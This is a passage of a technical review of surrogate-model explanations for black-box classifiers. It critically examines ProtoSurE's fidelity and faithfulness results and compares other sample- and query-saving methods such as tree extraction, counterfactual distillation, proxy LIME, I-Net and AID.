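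A little algebra shows what the prototypes do. For one class with weights wₖ, a sentence's score (apart from a constant) is

Σₖ wₖ cos(h, pₖ) = (Σₖ wₖ pₖ/|pₖ|) · h/|h|

The bracket on the right is a single fixed vector, so every ProtoSurE surrogate with a linear head gives the same outputs as an ordinary linear classifier on the sentence embeddings. The prototypes make the classifier easier to read, but they can't make it more powerful. When there are fewer prototypes than embedding dimensions, they restrict it.

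The surrogate adds up separate scores for each sentence, so it also misses anything that depends on how sentences combine. In "The room was lovely. It was the last pleasant thing about our stay", the second sentence changes how much the first one matters, but the surrogate gives the first sentence the same score it would get in a glowing review. The limitations Wei and colleagues list in the preprint include ignoring sentence order and interactions between sentences.

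### Fidelity from 32 to 1,024 inputs

The experiments used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and one test had GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, as a further target. Two of the four datasets were IMDB (film reviews) and Hotel (hotel reviews), where the targets had to label each review positive or negative. The other two were DBPedia, which contains descriptions taken from Wikipedia, and Consumer, which contains complaints about financial companies. Wei and colleagues cut both to four classes. The DBPedia classes were person, animal, building and natural place, which are easy to tell apart. The prompt asked for a single letter or digit with no explanation.

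In the preprint, Wei and colleagues report the surrogate's fidelity for all 16 combinations of open model and dataset:

| Target | IMDB | Hotel | DBPedia | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 90.7% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 98.7% | 87.0% | 84.4% |

The average is 89.6%, but the surrogate disagrees with Llama-3.2-3B on three in ten DBPedia texts, which makes it a poor guide to that model.

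To see how much data the surrogates need, Wei and colleagues trained them on 32 to 1,024 inputs. With Llama-3.1-8B on Hotel, fidelity was 96.5% at 128 inputs and 98.4% at 1,024. With Mistral-7B on DBPedia, it rose from 85.5% to 87.0% over the same range. Most combinations of model and dataset had reached 80% to 85% by 128 inputs, and additional data helped most on Consumer.

These results support the claim that a surrogate can get most of its fidelity from about a hundred inputs, but "near-maximum" is a generous description. On Hotel, the extra 896 inputs cut disagreements by more than half, from 3.5 per 100 reviews to 1.6. The published version of the paper reports that most datasets level off at 128 to 256 inputs, while the preprint reports that improvements level off after 512.

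The claim may be stronger than the results show, because surrogates with less data also got fewer training updates. Wei and colleagues trained every surrogate for 10 passes over its data in batches of 16, which means 80 updates for 128 inputs and 640 for 1,024. Some of the gain from more data may therefore come from longer training, in which case surrogates trained on 128 inputs could do even better than reported.

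The percentages are harder to judge because Wei and colleagues give no simple baseline for fidelity. If a target labelled 90% of hotel reviews positive, a surrogate that always answered "positive" would have 90% fidelity without learning anything. This matters less for IMDB, which is balanced. They also don't report the size of the test set or results from repeated runs on different samples. In the preprint, they mention 2,000 answered inputs for each combination. If the largest run used 1,024 of these and the rest were the test set, sampling error alone would be about one point in either direction at 96.5%.

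### What the 128 inputs leave out

The count of 128 leaves out the encoder's pretraining. Wei and colleagues compared five encoders, found average fidelities between 88.8% and 89.5%, and concluded that ProtoSurE is not limited to one encoder. All five were pretrained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fidelity comes from pretraining. Testing an encoder with random weights, or one trained on little text in the relevant language, would have been more informative.

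The count also leaves out the inputs used to choose the settings and measure fidelity. Wei and colleagues selected among 18 combinations of three learning rates and six numbers of prototypes.

The attribution scores may be the hardest part to obtain. Wei and colleagues got them from relevancy maps, which trace a prediction backwards through the target's attention layers. That requires access to the target's internals, which users of a commercial model don't have. An analyst could instead estimate the scores from outputs alone with SHAP, which measures how the output changes when different subsets of tokens are removed. In the preprint's comparisons, SHAP used 1,000 samples per text. At that rate, scoring 128 texts would take about 128,000 queries. New texts would need scores too, since the attention layer uses them for every sentence.

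Adding the attribution scores raised average fidelity by only 0.6 to 0.8 points, depending on the target, so an analyst who can't see inside the target could leave them out with little loss. The small effect may be explained by the formula in step 3. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens that would otherwise get equal attention, 5% each, and one of them has half of the total attribution. Adding the scores raises that token's share of the attention to only about 8%.

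### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and decision flips

Fidelity measures whether the surrogate's outputs match the target's. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate identifies the sentences the target relies on. They used the surrogate to rank each text's sentences by importance, removed some of them, and queried the target on the rest.

Let f be the target's confidence in the class it originally chose, and L the number of sentences:

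- Comprehensiveness is the drop in f when the l most important sentences are removed, averaged over l from 0 to L. A high value means that the target needed those sentences.
- Sufficiency is the drop in f when only the l most important sentences are kept, averaged in the same way. A low value means that those sentences were enough.
- Decision flip fraction is the share of sentences that have to go, most important first, before the target changes its answer. It is 1 if the answer never changes, and lower is better.
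- The top-sentence flip rate is the share of texts for which removing the single most important sentence changes the answer. Higher is better.
- Deletion rank correlation compares the importance ranking with the drop in f when each sentence is removed separately. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.
- Insertion rank correlation measures how steadily f rises as sentences return to an empty text, least important first. Higher is better.

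Suppose the target classifies a three-sentence review as positive with 96% confidence, which falls to 90% without the top sentence, 44% without the top two and 40% with no text. The drops are 0, 6, 52 and 56 points, so comprehensiveness is their average, 0.285. If confidence is 88% with only the top sentence and 94% with only the top two, the drops for sufficiency are 56, 8, 2 and 0 points, and their average is 0.165. The prediction flips once two of the three sentences are removed, so the decision flip fraction is 2/3.

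The preprint's formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency have an extra "1 −" in front of the average. This must be a misprint, because the preprint's tables include negative values of comprehensiveness, which would require confidence to drop by more than 1. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the ordinary average of the drops, though it measures them in log-probability.

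Wei and colleagues compared ProtoSurE with four methods that assign a score to each token. Besides SHAP, these were integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input; occlusion, which masks one token at a time; and DeepLIFT, which compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input. They averaged the token scores within each sentence to rank the sentences. The published table covers three targets and four datasets, or 12 cases for each metric:

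| Metric | ProtoSurE | Best other method on average | Cases where ProtoSurE is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.175 | 0.138, integrated gradients | 12 of 12 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.151, integrated gradients | 8 of 12 |
| Decision flip fraction (lower is better) | 0.700 | 0.722, integrated gradients | 11 of 12 |
| Top-sentence flip rate (higher is better) | 0.165 | 0.132, integrated gradients | 9 of 12 |
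| Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.100 | 0.092, occlusion | 6 of 12 |
| Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.335 | 0.327, integrated gradients | 5 of 12 |

(The comprehensiveness of 0.175 is the average of the 12 cases. The table itself prints 0.192.)

ProtoSurE has the best average on every metric and ranks first in 51 of the 72 comparisons. Its lead is clearest for comprehensiveness and very small for the two rank correlations, where it loses about half the time. For Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB, its deletion rank correlation is −0.035, below all four competitors', and SHAP and occlusion both beat it on sufficiency.

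The absolute values are less impressive than the ranking. A deletion rank correlation of 0.100 is slightly better than a random order. An analyst could get a perfect 1 by removing each sentence in turn, querying the target, and ranking the sentences by the drop, because that is what the metric checks. For a ten-sentence review, this takes eleven queries, including one for the full text. The occlusion baseline didn't do this, since it masked single tokens and averaged the results. Someone who can query the target and only wants to know which sentence in a short text matters most doesn't need a surrogate.

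These metrics also test only part of the explanation. They measure whether the room sentence mattered to the target, but not whether it mattered because it was about cleanliness. Swapping the "Cleanliness" and "Service" labels in the hotel example would not change any of the scores. ProtoSurE's explanations differ from a ranking of sentences because they use prototypes, but none of the six metrics measures whether the target uses anything that corresponds to the prototypes.

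### The results on GPT-4o-mini

Wei and colleagues tested the closed model, GPT-4o-mini, on Hotel and added SELF-EXP, which asks the model to explain its own answer, to the comparison. ProtoSurE scored best on all six metrics, with a comprehensiveness of 0.005 against 0.004 for SELF-EXP and negative values for SHAP and occlusion. Removing the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest therefore lowered the model's confidence by half a percentage point on average. A margin of 0.001 over the next method is no evidence that ProtoSurE explains this model better.

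A low comprehensiveness score doesn't necessarily mean that ProtoSurE chose the wrong sentences. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) recommends reading comprehensiveness together with sufficiency. If the chosen text is enough for the prediction but removing it changes little, the model could have reached the same answer from other cues. Hotel reviews often contain several such cues, because a happy guest praises the room, the staff and the breakfast, and any one of these would be enough. ProtoSurE's sufficiency of 0.001 on GPT-4o-mini fits that explanation. But if every sentence is enough by itself, the metrics can hardly distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

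Redundancy doesn't explain the deletion rank correlation, which was −0.239 for ProtoSurE and lower for the other three methods. All four methods ranked the sentences worse than a random order would on average.

The flip rate is also hard to reconcile with the comprehensiveness. Removing the top sentence changed GPT-4o-mini's answer in 19.7% of reviews. With two classes, a changed answer means confidence in the original answer fell from above 50% to below it. If the model had started at 95% confidence, those flips would have lowered the average by about 9 points, and increases to 100% on the other reviews could have offset at most 4 of those points. So either GPT-4o-mini was unusually unsure about the reviews that flipped, or the confidence figures don't measure what the formula describes.

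### Problems with deleting text

All these metrics depend on how the target responds to texts with parts missing. Researchers have often objected that such texts are unlike the model's usual inputs. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that this can happen when computing sufficiency, and *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) mentions that some of the resulting texts are ungrammatical and nonsensical. If the target's confidence drops on such a text, the missing words may have been important, or the model may just be reacting to broken English.

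*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes a softer alternative to deleting tokens, in which the analyst blanks out a random part of each token's embedding. The share that is blanked depends on the token's importance. This method requires control over the target's embeddings, so it wouldn't work for GPT-4o-mini.

Removing whole sentences, as Wei and colleagues did, is much less disruptive than removing tokens. The remaining text is still grammatical, though a pronoun may now refer to nothing. But their averages include the case where the target classifies an empty review, which affects short texts most. For a two-sentence review, comprehensiveness has three terms. The first is always zero and the last is the same for every method, so only the middle one depends on the explanation.

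Which explanation scores better can also depend on the metric. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of metric needs to be justified by the explanation's purpose. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) similarly reports that the explanations with the best token-level decision flip score may have the worst sufficiency.

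In the preprint's results for Mistral-7B on IMDB, ProtoSurE scores 0.365 on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and occlusion scores 0.154. On sufficiency, where lower is better, ProtoSurE scores 0.152 and occlusion 0.095. Removing the sentences that ProtoSurE picked therefore changed Mistral's predictions more, while the sentences that occlusion picked came closer to reproducing the predictions by themselves. An applicant who wants to know what to change in an application may care more about comprehensiveness, while a clerk who has to write a short justification may care more about sufficiency.

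### How many prototypes a reader can use

A surrogate with ten prototypes is easy to study because a reader can go through ten example sentences in a few minutes. In the preprint, Wei and colleagues found that using more prototypes raised fidelity only slightly. With Llama-3.1-8B on Hotel, fidelity was 96.7% with 10 prototypes, 98.0% with 40 and 98.2% with 100. They recommended using 20 to 40 prototypes.

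For the published version, Wei and colleagues tried up to 4,000 prototypes on DBPedia and Consumer. Comprehensiveness and the decision flip metrics generally improved with more prototypes, and the top-sentence flip rate and deletion rank correlation improved most noticeably up to about 1,000. The researchers suggest that more prototypes capture finer concepts. Adding prototypes therefore tends to increase measured faithfulness but makes the explanation less readable, since people won't study 1,000 example sentences.

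Showing only the closest prototype for each sentence, as in the hotel example, doesn't solve this. Suppose a sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype whose weight is 0.95, which contributes 0.87 to the score. If the sentence also has a similarity of 0.3 to each of 999 other prototypes, whose average weight is 0.01, these add another 3.0 in total. The prototype shown would then account for less than a quarter of the score.

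With so many prototypes, the weights are also not unique. The sentence score depends only on the prototypes' combined vector. Many encoders produce embeddings of 768 numbers, so infinitely many sets of weights on 1,000 prototypes can produce the same vector. One set might give "Cleanliness" a large positive weight and another a negative one, with the other weights compensating. Both surrogates would classify every text identically, so no number of additional queries could determine which weights describe the target.

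Very small training sets also can't provide the largest numbers of prototypes, because k-means can't form more clusters than there are sentences. Starting with 1,000 prototypes would require an average of nearly 8 sentences per text with 128 texts, and more than 31 with 32 texts. Film reviews may average 8 sentences, but short encyclopedia entries probably don't. Wei and colleagues don't state how many prototypes they used for each point on the learning curves, so it isn't clear whether any one surrogate had 128 training inputs, the best faithfulness scores and a readable number of prototypes.

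Training can also move a prototype away from the sentence that represents it. Letting the prototypes move raised average fidelity from 89.7% to 90.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 92.6% to 93.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Wei and colleagues write that the adjusted prototypes remain interpretable, but they support this only with worked examples like the hotel review. They didn't test whether people who read the explanations could predict what the target would do.

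A sentence may be too large a unit. "The room was spotless but the staff were rude" contains praise and a complaint, but it gets one embedding and one set of similarities. Wei and Zhu (2025), two of the three people who developed ProtoSurE, designed a related classifier, ProtoLens, that matches prototypes to parts of sentences.

### Figures that disagree

The two versions of the paper, and sometimes two tables within one version, give different figures for what should be the same quantity:

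| Quantity | First figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity at 128 inputs, Llama-3.1-8B on Hotel | 95.0% (preprint) | 96.5% (published) |
| Average fidelity in the published version | 89.6% (text) | 87.4% (table, whose 12 cases average 89.0%) |
| Average comprehensiveness in the published version | 0.189 (text) | 0.192 (table, whose 12 cases average 0.175) |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia | 0.271 (preprint) | 0.191 (published) |
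| Fidelity, Llama-3.2-3B on Consumer, in the preprint | 80.1% (main results) | 87.4% (test of attribution scores) |

Some of these discrepancies are harmless. The 89.6% average covers all four open models, but the published table leaves out Mistral-7B. The difference at 128 inputs could come from a different random sample.

Other discrepancies affect the conclusions. In the preprint, ProtoSurE led integrated gradients on comprehensiveness by 0.083 for Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia. In the published version, the figure for integrated gradients is the same, but ProtoSurE's lead is only 0.003. The 7-point gap in the last row is about ten times the benefit that Wei and colleagues credit to the attribution scores. That benefit appeared in all 12 combinations they tested, so it may well be real, but something else in the setup evidently matters far more. None of the discrepancies is large enough to overturn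 the finding that a small sample gives fairly high fidelity on these tasks, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a point or two.

### Controls from a later experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of ProtoSurE. The most useful missing control is a plain classifier trained on the same embeddings and target outputs. If it matched the target as often as ProtoSurE does, the fidelity would be due to the encoder and the training data, and would be little evidence in favour of the prototypes.

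In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this control for a different surrogate. Their targets were small language models fine-tuned for six two-class tasks, including film reviews and spam. J-Miner selects 16 signals inside the target that correspond to words, such as "bad" or "cash". It then fits a linear rule that predicts the target's output from which signals are present. Gao and colleagues also trained a small encoder to predict the 16 signals from the text, so that the rule could be run without the target.

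The encoder and the readable rule together had an average fidelity of 93.3%, compared with 92.8% for a plain classifier on the same encoder, and there was no significant difference on any of the six tasks. On IMDB the figures were 94.2% and 93.2%. Always giving the target's most common answer would have matched only 50% to 57% of its outputs, so both surrogates had learned a lot. The readable rule did not reduce fidelity. But the plain classifier did equally well without offering an explanation, so a fidelity above 90% is not evidence that an explanation is right. The same may be true of ProtoSurE, because a linear classifier on the embeddings could reproduce its outputs exactly.

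Gao and colleagues also found that fidelity and agreement with the target's internal signals can move in opposite directions. When they trained the encoder only to predict the signals, the rule's fidelity was 91.1% and the encoder's F1 score for detecting the signals (where 1 is perfect) was 0.686. Training it to match the target's outputs as well raised fidelity to 93.3% but lowered the F1 score to 0.655. Apart from the two terms that keep the prototypes presentable, ProtoSurE's training loss rewards only matching the target's outputs, not its internal signals.

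Two more of their controls would be easy to apply to ProtoSurE. In the first, Gao and colleagues deleted the words the rule pointed to and, separately, the same number of random words from the same text. The target's score moved in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often after the guided deletions than after the random ones. This removes much of the concern about unnatural inputs, because both texts have the same number of words missing. The second uses only cases where the target is wrong, so the surrogate can't agree with it just by being right. On 281 such cases, J-Miner's rule gave the target's answer 66.2% of the time, far below its overall fidelity of 88.8%.

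In the preprint, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoSurE's explanations can mislead when the surrogate fails to match the target, and they urge caution about using it where mistakes are costly, for example in medicine or law. The main text of the published version omits this warning. It cites healthcare, law and finance as areas where people need such explanations, and calls ProtoSurE "practical and feasible" for real-world use.

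## Experiments with other ways to save examples and queries

ProtoSurE needs few examples partly because it starts from a pretrained encoder. Other methods save examples or queries by using something else, such as artificial inputs, a cheaper model, a collection of other networks, or a pool of records to choose from. Whether such a method suits a small clinic or a credit union depends on both what it requires and what it saves.

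### Inventing inputs for each branch of a tree

TREPAN invented inputs for each branch of its tree, but these could be unrealistic. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, kept the idea and made the invented inputs more realistic. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the real inputs. Each component describes a cluster with its own average and spread for every feature, so the mixture can represent, for example, that older patients take more medicines.
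2. For each branch of the tree, draw n new inputs from the part of the mixture that meets all the conditions on that branch.
3. Query the target on these inputs and find the split that best separates its outputs.
4. Extend the tree where a split helps most, and repeat.

An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the branch. If only one input in 1,000 reaches it, getting 1,000 usable inputs takes about a million draws.

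The main test used a random forest that predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes from 384 features of 578 patients. The forest predicted real outcomes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24. Over 20 random splits of the data, the extracted trees had higher median fidelity at every tree size than born-again trees and trees from CART, a standard algorithm that generates no new inputs. The same was true for cart-pole, where the target is a policy that pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. On other datasets, the advantage over CART varied. For a forest trained on 97 prostate cancer patients, fidelity, also measured as F1, was 0.900 for the extracted tree and 0.818 for CART. For a forest that diagnosed skin diseases, the scores were 0.970 and 0.967.

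The method needs fewer real inputs because it makes many queries. For diabetes, n was 1,000, so a tree with 31 nodes, 15 of them splits, took at least 15,000 queries, far more than the 404 patients in the training set. For cart-pole, which has only four features, n was 200.

Bastani and colleagues also asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about a 31-node tree and a shorter list of if-then rules for the same forest. The students did better with the tree (p = 0.02). When they had to work out which rules applied to patients on arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. On cart-pole, the difference between the tree and a set of rules was not significant.

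These questions tested whether the students understood the surrogate, so an answer that was correct for the surrogate could still be false of the forest. The researchers checked this by querying the forest on sampled patients, which let them test four answers for each surrogate. All four of the tree's answers were also true of the forest, compared with three of the rule list's. Four questions are too few to show whether one format is more faithful than the other, but few studies of surrogates make this check at all.

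The tree also revealed a problem with the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted low risk for those who had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and high risk for the rest. A physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that patients who had them had at least seen a doctor, who might have recommended preventive steps. In the data, patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one, which fits the physician's explanation but doesn't prove it. A hospital that relied on the forest's predictions could withdraw preventive care from people who still needed it.

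Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in the forest's own predictions, so it was not an artifact of the tree. A list of the forest's most influential features would not have shown it, because none of the features in this part of the tree was among the top 40.

### Pairing examples with counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an input changed just enough to change the target's output. For a sentiment classifier, "I hated the movie" is a counterfactual of "I loved the movie". Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, used such pairs to train small language models to imitate larger ones. They asked GPT-4o to edit each text minimally so that its label would flip, then checked that the larger model's output did flip. Each training set of k examples was half real texts and half counterfactuals.

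In theory, inputs near the target's decision boundary are more informative. For logistic regression, the information in an input is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the target's probability for one class. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, about a fifth as much.

Counterfactual pairs help most when there are far fewer than a hundred examples. Across six text datasets, they raised average accuracy over ordinary distillation by 7.2 points with k = 8 examples and by only about 1 point with k = 128, and they gave no gain with k = 512. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 83.5% with 8 examples but fell from 91.2% to 90.7% with 128.

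This is only indirect evidence about surrogate explanations, because the trained models were language models that aren't interpretable, they were trained on true labels, and they were scored on accuracy rather than fidelity. The counterfactuals may also reinforce a wrong explanation. GPT-4o edits the words that ought to matter, such as "loved", so its pairs would not reveal that the target model also relies on an irrelevant word, such as "Posting" in LIME's atheism example.

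In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) extended the method to models that answer questions about a passage. Here a counterfactual is a passage edited to support a different answer. They first divided the training examples into three groups by margin, the gap between the larger model's two most likely choices for each word of the answer. They then distilled from 100 examples of each group. The F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 66.0% for the smallest-margin group and 72% to 73% for the other two.

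This seems to contradict the theory, since a small margin means that the larger model is nearly undecided. One possible reason is that the larger model makes more mistakes on such questions, and a student that copies them loses accuracy. When Kehelella and Dutta replaced half of the small-margin examples with counterfactuals, the average F1 score rose from 66.4% to 69.3%. Agreement with the larger model, which is closer to fidelity than F1 is, rose from 68.5% to 71.5%.

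However, the baseline used only small-margin examples, which had done worst in the first test. In that test, choosing clearer examples raised the score by 6 or 7 points, more than twice the gain from the counterfactuals. A comparison with randomly chosen examples would have been fairer. Finding the smallest margins also requires running the larger model on all the candidate examples, so selecting 100 examples takes many more than 100 queries.

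### Explaining an expensive model through a cheap one

To explain one output, LIME queries the model with about a thousand altered versions of the input text. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining 50 outputs of GPT-4o this way takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. Its method instead sends the altered texts to a small open model, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, and uses the resulting explanation for GPT-4o. This can work because language models often respond to similar inputs in similar ways.

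Two checks decide whether the small model may stand in:

- For each task, the analyst explains a sample of inputs through both models and measures how well each explanation predicts GPT-4o's outputs on the altered texts. The small model passes if its explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own, with 95% confidence. Sampling stops as soon as the result is clear, or after 50 inputs.
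- For each new input, the two models must give the same output. If they don't, the analyst pays to explain GPT-4o directly.

An input that passes needs only one query to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o, including the cost of the first check and of the inputs that had to go back to GPT-4o. In their detailed results, this figure applies only when the small model runs on the analyst's own hardware at no cost. With a paid service, the best small models saved about 87% on average. The saving was smallest for multiple-choice exam questions, at 79% with a paid service.

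The first check can also take many queries, up to 50,000 to GPT-4o at 1,000 per input, which is as many as explaining 50 inputs directly. The method therefore saves queries for someone with thousands of inputs to explain, but may not for someone with a few dozen.

Liu and colleagues also report "over 90% fidelity", but this is relative to GPT-4o's own explanations, which can be poor. The absolute figures for LIME explanations are lower:

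| Inputs | Fidelity of explanations from GPT-4o | Fidelity of explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| Exam questions, five subjects | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| Full film reviews | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| Chemistry questions, all | 80.4% | 58.6% |
| Chemistry questions where both models give the same answer | 80.4% | 73.4% |

On chemistry questions, the small model is a poor substitute for GPT-4o unless the second check removes the cases where the two models disagree. Liu and colleagues suggest that science questions require exact calculation, so small differences in ability change the answer. They expect the same problem with complex symbolic logic, where more inputs would have to go back to GPT-4o, reducing the saving. The first check covers only the average over a task, so an individual explanation can be wrong even when both models give the same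 answer.

They then tested whether the explanations helped shorten prompts. They removed the worked examples that an explanation ranked as least important, as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. In chemistry, they could remove 41.0% of the examples using the small model's explanations, compared with 49.2% using GPT-4o's own and 29.0% at random. This is better evidence than agreement between explanations because it measures the effect on GPT-4o's performance.

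### Learning to explain from other networks

An Interpretation Net, or I-Net, is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and outputs a decision tree, without querying that network. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues designed it for cases where privacy rules prevent access to the training data (*Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, 2024).

They generated many artificial datasets and trained a network on each. For every feature, they picked one of five kinds of distribution at random, with different settings for the two classes. They then trained the I-Net to turn each network's weights into a tree that gives the same outputs as that network on its own training data. Once trained, the I-Net needs only a new network's weights to produce a tree for it.

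On eight real datasets, mostly medical and financial, the I-Net's trees had an average fidelity of 86.2%. The best alternative, an ordinary tree fitted to 10,000 artificial inputs and the target's outputs on them, averaged 73.2%. Increasing the number of queries beyond 10,000 did not help, because the artificial inputs were distributed differently from the real data.

Marton and colleagues illustrate this with credit card customers in Taiwan. One tree fitted to artificial inputs had 82.7% fidelity on those inputs, which is all an analyst without real records could have measured, but only 25.3% on real customers. Its first split separated customers by whether an earlier payment had exceeded 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000.

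The I-Net's tree for the same data looks sensible, since it predicts default for customers whose last payment was at least three months late. But its fidelity was 75.8%, hardly better than the 74.7% or so that always answering "no default" would have achieved. This baseline follows from the failed tree, which predicted default for all but 7 customers and matched the network 25.3% of the time, so the network must have predicted default for roughly a quarter of them. The I-Net did better elsewhere. Its fidelity on one breast cancer dataset was 97.1%, compared with 83.6% for the best alternative.

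The results also depend heavily on how the artificial datasets are generated. With an earlier method, average fidelity was 50.7% rather than 86.2%. Because the I-Net takes the target network's weights as input, a target of a different size would presumably require a new I-Net and a new collection of networks. Users of a commercial model usually can't get its weights. Marton and colleagues also did not include a tree fitted to a hundred real records in this comparison, although many clinics could provide that many.

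### Choosing which records to use

An analyst can also choose carefully among real inputs instead of inventing new ones. LIMIS, a method by Yoon, Arik and Pfister, does this for local surrogates. For each input that needs an explanation, a trained selector picks a few relevant training inputs, and LIMIS fits a simple model to the target's outputs on them. The selector learns by trial and error, with a reward for higher fidelity. Each explanation uses few examples, but training the selector requires running the target on the whole training set and fitting a great many trial surrogates.

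*AID* (2021) describes a method for a hospital that pays for each query to an outside model and wants to send out as few patient records as possible. The method fits one surrogate for all the hospital's patients, in rounds. After each round, it compares the surrogate with the outside model on the patients already queried, trains a classifier to predict which other patients the two would disagree on, and queries some of those next.

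On an artificial dataset with a budget of 500 samples, AID reached 89.2% fidelity, compared with 72.7% for the best of four other methods. On real hospital records with 2,500 samples, it reached 92.9%, compared with 92.6% for the best competitor. The surrogate predicted death and ten diseases, and only about a fifth of these outcomes were positive, judging by the score of a nearly random method. A surrogate that always predicted "no" might therefore have matched the target in most cases.

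Another experiment compared AID with a version that picked patients at random and made the same number of queries, up to 5,000. AID gave better and steadier results for most numbers of queries. But the researchers scored both on how well they predicted the true outcomes, so the experiment shows a gain in accuracy, not necessarily in fidelity.

AID also has a theoretical guarantee, which depends on γ, the smallest gap between the target's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on any input. The number of random queries needed grows as 1/γ⁴, and the number of chosen queries roughly as 1/γ². The proof assumes that AID can sample directly from the patients on whom the two models disagree, but in practice it has to guess who they are. If the target's probability varies continuously between "yes" and "no", the gap is zero for some possible input, so neither bound is finite.

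### What each method counts and leaves out

| Method | What it counts as few | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tree extraction (Bastani and colleagues) | Real inputs: 404 patients | At least 15,000 queries for a 31-node tree |
| Counterfactual pairs (Hamman and colleagues) | Training texts: 8 to 512, half of them generated | Calls to GPT-4o; the labels that trained the larger model |
| Counterfactual passages (Kehelella and Dutta) | Training examples: 16 to 256, half of them generated | Running the larger model on all candidates; generated passages that fail the checks |
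| Cheap proxy (Liu and colleagues) | Spending on the expensive model | About 1,000 queries to the proxy per explanation, if it runs on the analyst's own hardware |
| I-Net (Marton and colleagues) | Queries and real inputs: none | Training the other networks and the I-Net; access to the target's weights |
| LIMIS | Training inputs per explanation | The target's outputs on the whole training set; training the selector |
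| Chosen queries (*AID*) | Queries: 500 to 5,000 | The pool of patient records to choose from; repeated refitting |

None of these comparisons holds the total budget fixed. AID comes closest because its chosen and random versions make the same number of queries, although choosing takes extra computation. The two counterfactual studies fix the number of training examples but not the resources used to generate or select them. Liu and colleagues account for costs most fully, but they compare the costs of two explanations of unequal fidelity and do not test how good an explanation of GPT-4o they could get for the same money with fewer queries per input.

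## Experiments on training without ground-truth labels

A surrogate meant to explain a target model should be trained on the target's outputs, even when true labels are available, because it should copy the target's mistakes too. For example, if a lender's model refuses applicants based only on their postcode, a decision tree trained on repayments would learn what makes a reliable borrower and probably miss the postcode rule, even if the lender knew which refused applicants would have repaid.

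The choice between the target model's outputs and ground-truth answers as training labels matters less when the target is accurate. If the target is right 95% of the time, the two sets of labels differ on about 6 of 128 training examples.

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, write that training on the target's outputs substantially improves fidelity, but they cite older studies for this and did not test it. Their experiments compared inputs for the surrogate. The targets were linear models with up to 190,991 features, such as the Facebook pages a person had liked, and the surrogates were trees at most five levels deep. Trees that used groups of related features had higher fidelity than trees that used individual features on eight of nine datasets, with an average gain of 6 points over all nine.

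### Why two good models agree anyway

Two classifiers that are good at the same task agree most of the time, even if neither is a copy of the other. Suppose there are two classes, each classifier is right on 95% of inputs, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of inputs. That is slightly above ProtoSurE's average fidelity of 89.6%. A model that always gave the true answer would match a 95% accurate target on 95% of inputs without reproducing any of its errors.

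Unequal classes can raise agreement further. One task in Ramon and colleagues' study was to find the 4% of news posts that were about atheism. Always answering "no" would have matched the target about 96% of the time, and the extracted trees reached 96.1% and 96.4%.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) describe three independently trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The first can agree with the third on at most 60% of inputs, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%. The second agrees more because it is more accurate, although neither was trained to copy the third. To separate copying from accuracy, Stanton and colleagues train another student in the same way but from an independent teacher. If that student agrees with the original teacher as often as the original teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from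 accuracy on the task.

A simpler control is to train the same kind of surrogate on true labels and measure how often it agrees with the target. Distill-and-Compare, an auditing method, also trains one model on the target's outputs and another on real outcomes. The comparison is most informative on inputs the target gets wrong, because copying the target and solving the task give different answers only on those inputs.

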